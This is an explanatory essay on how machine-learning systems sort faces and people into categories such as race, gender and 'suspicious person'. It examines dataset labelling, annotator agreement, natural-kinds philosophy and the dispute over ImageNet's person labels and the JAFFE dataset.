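# Arbitrary and politically loaded categories in machine profiling of faces and people

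## How machine-learning systems sort people into categories

Machine profiling is the use of software to assign a person a category or score, based on data about them, in order to describe them or predict what they will do. The data may be an application form, a purchase history or a photograph of a face. A category is one of several options, such as "female", "East Asian" or "suspicious person". A system's taxonomy is its full set of categories, including any hierarchy among them. People write taxonomies, usually before the system has processed anyone's data. For example, software that sorts faces into five races does so because someone chose five, and it assigns every face it receives to one of them.

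Machine-learning systems sort people into categories such as race, gender, character and risk group, and a camera could capture much more of some of these than of others. Recital 16, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sex, age, hair colour and tattoos alongside personality traits, religion, membership of a national minority and sexual or political orientation. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) point out in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* that researchers have also built systems meant to label faces as beautiful or not, and to read criminality or intelligence from them. Risk groups, such as likely shoplifters, are based on what a person might do. In their essay *Excavating AI* (2019), the AI scholar Crawford and the artist Paglen found people labelled "loser" and "kleptomaniac" in ImageNet, one of the most widely used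 collections of training images.

### Identification and profiling

A phone that unlocks for its owner compares a new image of a face with a stored one and returns a match or no match. This works without anyone defining categories of people. Scheuerman and colleagues call it facial recognition, and use the term facial classification for software that labels features of a face, such as its apparent gender or ethnicity. Of the 92 face databases whose documentation they read, 34 held no information about race or gender, which fits their observation that matching a face to an individual needs only a unique identifier, such as a name or a number.

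Regulators and testers distinguish identifying people from categorising them in much the same way. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the AI Act's definitions, describes "biometric identification" as establishing who someone is by comparison with a database, and "biometric categorisation" as assigning people to specific categories. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face software from many developers. Its *Face Technology Evaluations* page announces the split of its old testing programme into one for recognition, which means identifying who is in an image, and one for analysis, which includes estimating a person's age.

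The separation is less clean in engineering, since some developers use classification to aid recognition. "Profiling" also has a narrower legal sense. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling; profiling requires some prediction, assessment or judgement of the person, and the purpose of the sorting matters. That definition suits a regulator who must decide when extra duties apply. The broad sense is more useful for asking where categories come from, because that question applies to a list of two genders or seven races even before anyone uses it to predict anything.

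### From a photograph to a label

FairFace is a dataset of 108,501 faces that includes photographs posted on the image-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it because white faces dominated existing datasets, and models trained on those datasets did worse on people who weren't white. They also described their procedure in more detail than most.

FairFace, a dataset of face images labeled by race, started from the racial groups of the US Census Bureau. It counts Latino as a race, though many classifications treat it as an ethnicity, on the ground that people can judge it from a face. It separates Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because these "look clearly distinct". It omits Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because very few examples were found, which leaves seven groups. Each choice had a reason, but a team with other reasons would have produced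 a different list. A model trained on FairFace will assign a picture of a Native American to one of these seven groups.

Next, Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, who judged its race, gender and age group. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, the face went to three new workers, and the researchers discarded it if they could not agree either. So our photograph is labeled "Southeast Asian" because at least two strangers thought the person looked it. Discarding faces this way removes some of those that people find hardest to place, which must make the categories look a little more clear-cut in the dataset than they are in real life.

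A model then learns to reproduce the labels. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds it one labelled face after another and slightly adjusts the numbers to bring its output closer to the recorded label. Its only information about the people pictured comes from the pixels and the annotators' labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo used an early model of this kind to check their own data, re-examining by hand the faces for which its output differed from the label.

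Given a face that no annotator has seen, the trained model computes a score for every category in the taxonomy, and the program reports the category with the highest score. It may report "Southeast Asian" even when that category scored only slightly higher than the next.

Crawford and Paglen describe a training dataset as having three layers: the taxonomy, the individual categories (which they call classes) and the labelled images. Their example is JAFFE, a 1998 set of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions. For the taxonomy, JAFFE's makers decided that a photograph of a face can show emotions. For the categories, they decided that there are six emotions and a neutral state, and hence that a neutral face exists. For the images, somebody decided that a given picture shows an angry woman, though it shows a woman acting angry in a laboratory. Crawford and Paglen hold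 that every layer is political, which one can doubt while accepting that a person made a choice at each.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, found that documentation for face recognition datasets rarely explains why its makers chose their race and gender categories, which gives "a false impression of objectivity". For one face dataset, the only information given about the labels is that someone added them by hand. The survey also notes that a race label assigned from a photograph records race as the annotator perceived it. This applies even to FairFace, whose makers were open about their choices.

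### Ground truth and accuracy

Engineers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth, and use them both to train the model and to score it. To score it, they hold back some labelled images as a test set, run the model on them, and calculate the share for which its output matches the label. This share, called accuracy, measures agreement with the labels, so it is informative about the people only to the extent that the labels are.

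Suppose the annotators of a test set of 1,000 faces have marked 50 short-haired women as male and made no other mistakes. A model that has learned to make the same mistakes scores 100 per cent, while one that gets everyone's gender right scores 95 per cent. A buyer who compares the scores will choose the worse model.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged example (or a sample of them, in the two largest sets). A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The study estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent, and found 2,916 errors among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, or nearly 6 per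 cent.

They then scored models against both the original labels and the corrected ones. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on the sets they studied in detail. On the mislabelled examples, though, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. In a dataset with somewhat more errors than ImageNet, choosing a model by its accuracy on the original labels would have meant choosing the wrong one.

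Most of those image labels concerned objects and animals, where a second look usually settles the matter. Labels for people are often worse placed. UTKFace is a set of more than 20,000 faces with labels for age, gender and race, and according to AICIP, the University of Tennessee group that distributes it, an algorithm named DEX estimated the "ground truth" and one human annotator double-checked it. DEX was itself a trained model. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page explains that its makers trained it on celebrity photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, and then on labels of apparent age, meaning how old people look to others. A model that scores well on UTKFace therefore agrees, to a large extent, with an earlier model. (ETH Zurich presents DEX as an estimator of age. How AICIP got race out of it is not obvious.)

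Software's estimates of age can be checked against records of people's true ages. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation of NIST's analysis tests, lists millions of visa and border photographs for which NIST knows the person's age to the day. On good-quality application photographs of people between 14 and 30, the software's errors averaged 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. No comparable record exists for "trustworthy" or "suspicious", and asking more annotators to judge a face only adds more opinions.

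### Fixed lists, typed lists and questions

The pipeline so far produces a classifier with a fixed list. UTKFace stores race as a digit from 0 to 4, for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", and its makers give Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people as examples of the last. A classifier trained on those digits cannot answer "Latino", however plain the case. To change the list, somebody has to relabel the images and train again. Researchers still build such classifiers, often as a small addition to a larger general model: *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) describes simple classifiers for gender and ethnicity trained on the numerical features that vision-language models extract from faces. (A vision-language model is one that handles images and text together.)

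In zero-shot classification, the user types the list of categories, and nobody supplies labelled examples of them. The method became prominent with CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the internet to match each image with the text that accompanied it. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user puts each category into a phrase such as "A photo of a doctor". The model turns the image and every phrase into strings of numbers, measures how close each phrase's numbers are to the image's, and converts the results into scores that add up to one. It then assigns the image to the category with the highest score.

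The categories thus now come from the user instead of the dataset. Radford and colleagues write that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". As an example of a worrying use, they describe giving the model pictures from a department store and asking it to pick out the shoplifters. A user can also type people's names instead of categories, and the model then identifies people instead of profiling them. Given photographs of celebrities and 100 names, CLIP chose the right name 59.2 per cent of the time.

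CLIP also shows how much a fixed list of categories depends on its annotators. Zero-shot CLIP matched the race label for 58.3 per cent of the faces that FairFace labels White. A classifier trained on FairFace's labels, using the same CLIP image features, matched it for 93.4 per cent. Some of that gap presumably arises because the trained classifier learned how FairFace's annotators tended to separate the categories.

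The procedure remains standard. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) used it to sort celebrity photographs into blonde and non-blonde, and its researchers had to choose the words for each category. They used four descriptions for blonde, including "golden" and "platinum blonde", and a longer list for non-blonde that included "dark", "auburn" and "bald".

With the newest kind of system, a vision-language model that answers in text, a user uploads a photograph and asks any question about it. The same interface therefore handles the two tasks that testers keep separate. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* described early use of such a model in 2023, and its examples of what people asked included "what", "where" and "who is this?". The user's question often supplies the categories, even though the system displays no list of them. "Is this person gay or straight?", for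 example, offers two. *VLAgeBench* (2026), a test of age estimation from faces, notes that the wording of the question critically affects how well these models do without special training.

A model that answers in text can decline to categorise a person, unlike an ordinary classifier with a closed list. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tests for this with questions about a person's competence, trustworthiness or suitability for a job where the picture offers no evidence except appearance. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) put the "gay or straight" question to Google and OpenAI models about 150 computer-generated faces, and both consistently refused, typically replying that appearance cannot settle it. But the models did use these categories when the researchers asked them to edit pictures so that the person looked gay or straight and of a given race. The OpenAI model refused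 17 to 30 per cent of these requests, depending on the set of faces, and the Google model refused almost none.

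## What makes a category arbitrary and what makes it politically loaded

People chose the seven races in FairFace, just as they chose to sort blood into A, B, AB and O. Critics call lists of races both arbitrary and political, but hardly anyone says either about blood groups. These are separate criticisms, and one can apply to a category without the other.

A category is arbitrary if people could draw its boundary elsewhere without contradicting the data or undermining the category's stated purpose. For example, a library that issues adult cards at 18 could issue them at 17 or 19 and run much as before. Blood groups A and B are not arbitrary, because their red cells carry different antigens (molecules that another person's immune system may attack), and a hospital that merged the two groups would give some patients blood that harmed them.

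A category is politically loaded if its definition or use favors one side in a dispute over who people are or how others should treat them. A form that offers only two genders favors one side through its definition of gender. A hotel's record of its guests' nationalities is routine, but it becomes loaded if the police use it to choose which guests to question. Because loadedness depends on a dispute, a category can become loaded even if its definition doesn't change.

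In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call a concept "essentially contested" when people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting, ways; their examples include race and gender. They separate disputes over how to measure an agreed concept from disputes over which concept to measure, and hold that the choice of concept is a matter of values. If they are right, more data won't settle what "Latino" should mean, though it may settle how many people fit a given definition.

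Critics often fail to distinguish these two complaints from four others. One of the four is that a category is unreliable, meaning that repeated or independent labelling gives different results. The exact age at which legal adulthood begins is arbitrary, but the category is very reliable, since any two clerks with the same birth certificates will agree on who is an adult.

A label is invalid if it does not measure what it names. Santo (2024), in *Facing Identity*, describes alllooksame.com, a website from the early 2000s that showed visitors portraits and asked them to tell Chinese, Japanese and Korean people apart. Visitors found this very hard. Whatever one thinks of the three categories, the site's lesson was that a face is poor evidence for them. (Students at Stanford later trained software to do it anyway.)

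Whether a label is offensive depends partly on who receives it. *Humans Categorise Humans* (Goriunova, 2020) reports that an app trained on ImageNet's labels for people labelled one scholar a "creep" and a "weirdo", and that she didn't mind. Replacing a slur with a polite word still leaves the same people in the same category.

Finally, a category is conventional if it exists because people agreed on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives "culinary vegetables" as a grouping that reflects human interests but is not arbitrary. Classifying plums as vegetables, for example, would soon cause a cook problems.

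### Five test cases

Blood group is neither arbitrary nor politically loaded when a transfusion service uses it. Patients, donors and doctors all want it used for the same purpose. If an employer hired by blood group in the belief that it reveals temperament, that use would be loaded, even though the boundaries between the groups would be unchanged.

Legal adulthood is arbitrary within limits. Little about a person changes on their eighteenth birthday, but a law that lets adults sign contracts needs a cutoff somewhere, and 18 and a half would work as well as 18, though four or forty would not. The cutoff is barely politically loaded where everyone accepts it. It becomes loaded once campaigners demand the vote at 16, because using it then means taking a side in that dispute.

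Universities invented the rank of "associate professor" and could have managed with fewer ranks. Still, a personnel office can look up who holds it, and few people outside promotions committees dispute it. The label loses its validity when an annotator has to judge it from a photograph. The picture shows age, clothes, sex, skin colour and perhaps a bookshelf, so the label records what the annotator thinks associate professors look like. It also becomes political if someone acts on it, for example to decide which conference guests to invite on stage. ImageNet had similar labels. Goriunova mentions 1,614 pictures filed under "chief executive officer".

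"Latino" is usually both arbitrary and loaded. A definition might turn on language, ancestry or birthplace, and the choice would affect whether Brazilians and Spaniards count. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) ask which trait a government should record for someone who is both Black and Hispanic, as many people in the Caribbean are. They also recount the fight over letting Americans give more than one race in official statistics, which the government allowed in 1997. People who identified as multiracial marched on Washington for the change, but many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that policy relied on.

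A clear purpose can remove most of the arbitrariness from a category but leave it politically loaded. If a survey is meant to count the people who call themselves Latino, its designers have little choice about whom to include, but people will keep fighting over the count if it affects funding or representation.

**"Suspicious person"** is the worst of the five. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) mentions systems that check visitors to concert halls and sports venues against a watchlist "for suspiciousness". Preventing theft or violence is a real purpose, but it gives a guard no way to decide whether to mark five people in a crowd or fifty. The word describes the observer's reaction at least as much as the person observed, who bears the consequences.

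### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that grouping things by likeness alone cannot avoid arbitrary boundaries. He named his result the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because by his way of counting, the ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other.

Take three people: Ana, Ben and Chloe. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each of them, and two predicates that are true of exactly the same people count as one. Each predicate then corresponds to a set of people, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets:

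- nobody
- Ana; Ben; Chloe
- Ana and Ben; Ana and Chloe; Ben and Chloe
- all three

Ana and Ben appear together in exactly two sets, "Ana and Ben" and "all three". Ana and Chloe also appear together in two, and so do Ben and Chloe. If similarity is the number of shared predicates, every pair is equally similar.

The same holds for any number of people. With *n* people there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two people share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a shared predicate must be true of both and can be true or false of each of the others. Among ten people, any two share 256 of the 1,024 predicates. Also counting the predicates that are false of both people doesn't make any pair more alike than another, since every pair then agrees on exactly half.

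Many of these predicates seem silly. "Ana and Chloe" might pick out the people who were born on a Tuesday or own a canoe, and nobody would sort people that way. But excluding the silly predicates means deciding which features matter, and counting shared predicates can't justify that decision. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) discussed the ugly duckling theorem alongside Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. He treated both as cases of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

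The theorem is easy to overuse because it assumes that every predicate has equal weight, whereas a purpose makes some predicates matter more than others. Suppose Ana and Ben have blood group A, Chloe has group B, and the purpose is transfusion. Then Ana resembles Ben in the respect that matters, whatever anyone's values are, and writing "A" on Chloe's card would only endanger her. The purpose determines which features matter, and who belongs together then depends on the facts about those features. So one category can be much better than another for a given purpose, even though the theorem is true. The theorem also holds for ducks and minerals, so it provides no special reason to think that categories of people are political.

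A program that clusters faces needs a measure of similarity, and somebody has to choose the features and weights, or a training task that produces them. This counts against the idea that software can find "the" groups in a set of faces by itself. The choice is hardest to justify when a dataset's makers release it for any use, because they have no particular purpose to base it on.

### Natural kinds and social construction

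Philosophers have long argued over whether there are natural kinds, groupings that reflect the structure of the world rather than people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a natural grouping, all samples of zinc, with an arbitrary one made up of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. German cars and altars fall somewhere in between, as does "footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*. Most of the categories that profiling systems use also fall in between.

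On one strict account of natural kinds, there can be no smooth transition from one kind to another. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon 18, and no atom lies in between. Age and skin colour fail this test. Brigandt explains in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* that many philosophers now hold a looser view, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, with varied members and vague edges. Richard Boyd wanted some mechanism that holds the cluster together, while Matthew Slater asks only that the cluster be stable. By Slater's standard, a category of people could be real without being sharp or biological, provided that membership allows reliable inferences about other things. The category "suspicious-looking" probably allows few such inferences, except about how guards will behave.

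John Dupré holds that there are countless real ways to divide up the same things. Gardeners call the calla lily a lily and botanists place it outside the genus *Lilium*, and on his view neither group is mistaken. Brigandt adds that people's aims for a category, including ethical and political ones, help determine where its boundary should run. His cases include race and gender. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, agrees that taking human aims seriously is defensible, but argues that it does not fit with traditional realism about kinds. In practice, on either view, someone writing a category list needs to mention what a category is for when defending its boundary.

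"Socially constructed" is ambiguous in this context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* distinguishes the construction of representations from the construction of human kinds or traits. Everyone can agree that people made up the concept of an associate professor. The further claim that universities brought associate professors themselves into existence is also true, but that doesn't make them any less real.

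Ian Hacking used a grimmer pair of examples to resist the view that everything is constructed and nothing discovered. "Child abuse" became a category among Denver paediatricians in 1961, and investigators found abused children. "Satanic ritual abuse" was also a category that people made, but when a British inquiry in the 1990s examined the reported cases, it could substantiate none of them. Both categories have a social history, and only one of them turned out to have members. (People may also change in response to a label, which makes human categories harder to study than zinc.)

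### Agreement between annotators

Dataset makers often check their labels by seeing whether annotators agree. Suppose two annotators look at the same 100 faces and each calls 20 of them suspicious:

| | B: suspicious | B: not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: suspicious** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **A: not suspicious** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two people agree on 84 of the 100 faces, calling 12 "suspicious" and 72 "not suspicious." If each had picked 20 faces at random, they would still agree on about 68% by chance. Both would say "suspicious" for about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faces and "not suspicious" for about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

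Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these annotators were halfway between the two. Of the 28 faces that at least one annotator called suspicious, they agreed on only 12.

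Agreement between people matters a great deal for labels on faces, because the annotators' answers become the ground truth. Jacobs and Wallach set such agreement aside as less relevant to quantitative methods, and concentrate on whether measurements of something unchanged stay the same over time. They cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

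Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate their labels can be. If there is a right answer for each face, then at least one annotator is wrong about each of the 16 disputed faces, so their average error rate is at least 8%. But high agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. If both annotators were told to label everyone in a hood suspicious, kappa would rise to nearly 1 without anyone having learned anything about theft.

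A shared stereotype works like an unwritten version of that instruction. If both annotators have absorbed the same idea of what a thief looks like, they will pick the same 20 faces. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, divides measurement errors into random and systematic ones. Random errors differ from one annotator to the next and show up as disagreement, but a systematic error that all the annotators share does not. A model trained on their labels could be even more consistent than the annotators, since it can return the same score for the same picture every time.

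A similar problem occurs in medicine. Bowker and Star report research which found that doctors favour certain causes of death when completing death certificates, that these preferences vary by region, and that autopsies often contradict the certificates. Two doctors from the same region might therefore agree and both be wrong. An autopsy can expose their error, but no comparable test can establish whether a person is "suspicious".

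### Whether the label measures what it names

Another question is construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven aspects. They treat it as a matter of degree that needs support from evidence and argument. The aspects apply to "suspicious person" in a shop roughly as follows.

| Aspect | What one would ask |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible at all? |
| Content | Is it clear what "suspicious" means, and does the label cover all of that and nothing else? |
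| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that have themselves passed such checks? |
| Discriminant | Does it really track something else, such as skin colour or cheap clothes? |
| Predictive | Do the people it marks go on to steal more often than others? |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers have good reason to believe about theft? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when the shop uses it? |

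A stereotype can easily pass the plausibility check, because stereotypes seem plausible. Comparing a measure with other measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it would probably agree with other scores that also rely on arrests. This agreement would give "a false sense of security", since arrests miss many crimes and include some innocent people.

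The predictive check looks the most promising for the shop, but guards who watch the 20 marked customers more closely will catch more thieves among them even if the marks don't predict theft. In a fair test, the guards would have to watch everyone equally, or not know who was marked until the count was over.

### Is all classification of people political?

Bowker and Star argue "that all category systems are moral and political entities", a much broader claim than the one so far, that some categories are loaded and others are not. They reached this view by studying disease statistics, tuberculosis wards, nursing and apartheid. One can set out their case in four steps: the data do not determine the categories; so someone chooses them; the choice reflects interests; and the categories then distribute advantages and burdens. They write that every category favours some point of view, which makes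 the choice "not bad, but dangerous".

**The data do not determine the categories.** The ugly duckling theorem and a good deal of history support this. The first International Classification of Diseases had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the census sheets then in use. By 1930 international statistics classified an adult's death by starvation as misfortune and a child's as homicide, a distinction no post-mortem could have revealed.

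Realists object that many categories are useful because they track real similarities (*Natural Kinds*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Blood groups are an example. The data may also greatly narrow the options and still leave more than one. So the premise is true of "Latino" and "suspicious person", mostly true of adulthood, and close to false of blood groups when the purpose is transfusion.

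Bowker and Star write that "someone, somewhere", often a committee, has to settle the details of a classification. Yet they write that "no one is in control of infrastructure", and describe systems so complex that nobody can predict what they will do. Officials have revised the disease classification roughly every ten years since the 1890s, and each revision keeps most of the one before. A developer who downloads a face dataset takes over its categories in the same way, perhaps without reading the list.

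This weakens the premise as a claim about blame. It does less to weaken the claim that things could have been different, because a developer who keeps an inherited list could still have changed it or used another.

**The choice of categories reflects interests.** In one of Bowker and Star's examples, from a health insurer, doctors wanted very fine categories so that they could bill for each procedure separately. Administrators and data-entry staff wanted fewer, broader ones to save work, and the public saw only the finished forms.

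But conflicting interests may produce a compromise that nobody wanted, and the size of a census sheet can limit the categories without serving anyone's interest. Bowker and Star concede that there is "no simple prediction" from a set of alliances to a particular classification. Sometimes everyone shares the interest, as with safe blood. The claim that interests shaped a category list therefore needs evidence for each list, beyond the fact that the people who wrote it had interests.

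**The categories distribute advantages and burdens.** The clearest case is apartheid South Africa, which from 1950 sorted its people into four main racial groups that determined where they could live, work and study. More than 100,000 people appealed against their classification, and the authorities rejected most appeals.

A defender of classification can reply that the laws did the harm, since a demographer could use the same four categories to document inequality, and a label that nobody acts on may burden no one. This is partly right, which is why the definition of a loaded category covers how the category is used as well as how it is defined. But the pass laws could not have worked without a way to assign each person to a group, so the classification was part of how they operated. Jacobs and Wallach go further and count consequences as part of a measurement's validity. That is harder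 to accept fully, because a blood test is no less accurate when someone misuses the result. It seems clearer to call the misuse wrong without calling the test invalid.

One objection to the conclusion is that if everything is political, calling a category political is uninformative. Bowker and Star count even the victory of VHS over Betamax videotapes among the choices that carry moral weight. Calling "suspicious person" political is true but useless if it is political only in the sense that a videotape is.

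Political loadedness comes in degrees, and Bowker and Star rely on this. They call the disease classification a "more muted" case and apartheid's categories "much more obviously politically laden". They also suggest questions for comparing cases: whether the person chose the category or had it imposed, who can remove it, whether it is reversible, and how widely others accept it.

Being labelled suspicious by a shop's cameras is very different from holding the title of associate professor, whether or not videotapes are political. An associate professor applied for the title, can resign it, and loses little if a stranger fails to recognise it. Someone the cameras mark as suspicious never asked for the label, may not know about it, and probably has no one to appeal to.

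However, if critics accept that categories can be politically loaded to different degrees, they cannot object to a particular list just by saying that "all classification is political," because that applies equally to the lists they would keep. They have to say what the dispute over a given category is, which side its use favors, and who is harmed.

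## The ImageNet person labels and the dispute over the politics of datasets

The best-known case against a particular list of categories concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford announced in 2009. It grew to about 14.2 million images under 21,841 headings. By November 2024 researchers had cited the original paper more than 76,000 times, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). About 8 per cent of the images, nearly 1.2 million, belonged to 2,832 categories of person. Some of these categories were plain descriptions, such as "trumpeter", but others were insults. Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac".

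### How the person categories got in

The headings came from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed at Princeton in the 1980s. It groups nouns with the same meaning, such as "car" and "auto", and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. A database of English has to contain "loser" and "kleptomaniac" because English speakers use both words, but including them did not imply that they could be used to label photographs.

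The pictures were a later idea. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) reconstruct its history from fifteen papers, talks and articles. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum told Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, about an abandoned plan to illustrate every WordNet concept with one picture. Li decided to do it on a far larger scale and to "map out the entire world of objects".

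Her team typed each noun into several image search engines, along with variants and translations, and saved the results. Only about one result in ten matched the noun, so people had to check them. One team member calculated that undergraduates would need 19 years to do this, so the team turned to Mechanical Turk, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures. A worker saw a single concept with its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on each picture that contained the concept. A picture went into ImageNet if enough workers had clicked on it.

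WordNet's compilers had listed the word "loser", a search engine had returned pictures for it, and workers had picked out the ones that seemed to fit. Nobody had to decide whether a photograph can show that someone is a loser. ImageNet's makers required more agreement among workers for concepts that were harder to judge, but a few pictures could still pass by chance. For example, if a search for "kleptomaniac" returns 1,000 pictures, each of three workers clicks on a fifth of them at random, and a picture needs all three clicks, about eight pictures will get in (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

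Real workers don't click at random, which makes the problem worse. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Li and other makers of ImageNet, gives two reasons. People tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains something, and search engines put the most distinctive pictures first. A search for "Bahamian", for example, brings up people in traditional costume, and workers readily confirm the label, although a photograph often can't show whether someone is Bahamian.

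ImageNet's makers screened the words once, in 2009, by removing every concept that WordNet's definition marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur. This missed slurs that WordNet had not marked, and it kept ordinary unkind words.

ImageNet became famous through an annual competition that used almost none of its person categories. From 2010 to 2017, research groups tried to label pictures from a subset of 1,000 categories. More than 100 of those were breeds of dog, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes, and three were kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. (Crawford and Paglen write that the subset left out people altogether, which is slightly inaccurate.) In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won by a wide margin, a result that researchers often credit with starting the boom in deep learning. The other 2,829 person categories rarely came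 up at technical conferences, but anyone could download them, and they stayed online for a decade.

### The argument of "Excavating AI"

Crawford and Paglen hold that the insults are a symptom of something that also affects ImageNet's blander labels. They attribute three assumptions to systems trained on labelled pictures:

1. Concepts such as "corn", "gender" and "loser" exist, and they are fixed, universal and internally consistent.
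2. Some essence unites all the things that fall under a concept, and it shows in how those things look.
3. Statistical methods can find this visible essence in a collection of labelled pictures, so that the label captures it.

They reply that nobody has established any of this, and that the idea of visible essences has an ugly history in physiognomy and race science. If losers have no common look, then the label "loser" records somebody's decision about how to see a person, and labelling people is "itself a form of politics". On this view no dataset can be neutral, even if its makers delete the insults or balance the mix of faces.

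The weakest part is the claim that the technology rests on these assumptions, because an experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that it does not. They took 143 of ImageNet's inoffensive person categories, with 1,000 pictures each, and trained a standard network to tell them apart. It labelled 55.9 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with less than 1 per cent expected from guessing. It scored 89 per cent on "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. No photograph of such a person exists. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, workers had approved them, and the network had learned to recognise the artefacts.

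An engineer can build a classifier that works, by the usual measure, without believing in essences. The pictures that carry a label only need to share some regularity. Crawford and Paglen are therefore wrong about what the method requires, but their worry about its use becomes more serious, because a buyer can't tell from a high score whether the category is visible. Anyone who runs the classifier on a stranger's photograph and believes the answer is making the assumptions that the engineer didn't need.

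They also weaken their case by using the same argument for "corn" and "kleptomaniac", since corn plants have a good deal in common, including how they look. Elsewhere in the essay they raise a better objection, one that lets readers see which labels are faulty and why. Drawing on the linguist George Lakoff, they point out that nouns vary from concrete to abstract and from descriptive to judgmental, but ImageNet treated them all alike.

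A category's place in the hierarchy can also favor one side in a dispute about people, whatever the category is called. ImageNet put "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist". Crawford and Paglen compare this with the Library of Congress, which shelved books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until 1972, when librarians won a campaign to change it.

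### JAFFE and its creator's reply

Crawford and Paglen use JAFFE, a small dataset of Japanese women's facial expressions, as their worked example. They read its makers' choices as claims that there are six emotions plus a neutral state and, more ambitiously, that a woman's expression corresponds to what she feels in a fixed and uniform way.

Michael Lyons made JAFFE with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objected to this account and to how Crawford and Paglen had used the pictures. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) went through their statements one at a time and called nearly all of them false.

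By his account, JAFFE began in 1996 as an experiment on how people perceive faces. Volunteers at Kyushu University received Japanese words for six expressions and for an expressionless face. They watched their own reflection and photographed themselves attempting each one three or four times. Sixty Japanese women then rated every picture on a five-point scale for each of the six expression words. The researchers compared each picture's six average scores with a mathematical model of how cells in the visual cortex respond to faces, and did not train a classifier. A file distributed with the pictures warns that the expressions "are never pure expressions of one emotion" and that each label gives only the expression the volunteer was asked to pose.

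The observers' highest-rated word matched the requested one for every happy picture and 97 per cent of the sad ones, but for only 25 per cent of the fearful ones, which they more often saw as surprise or disgust. A later study showed some of the pictures to both Japanese and American participants. In one case, 82 per cent of the Japanese participants saw anger, compared with 34 per cent of the Americans. These figures, which come from JAFFE's makers and their collaborators, are better evidence against a fixed link between facial expression and feeling than anything in Crawford and Paglen's discussion of JAFFE.

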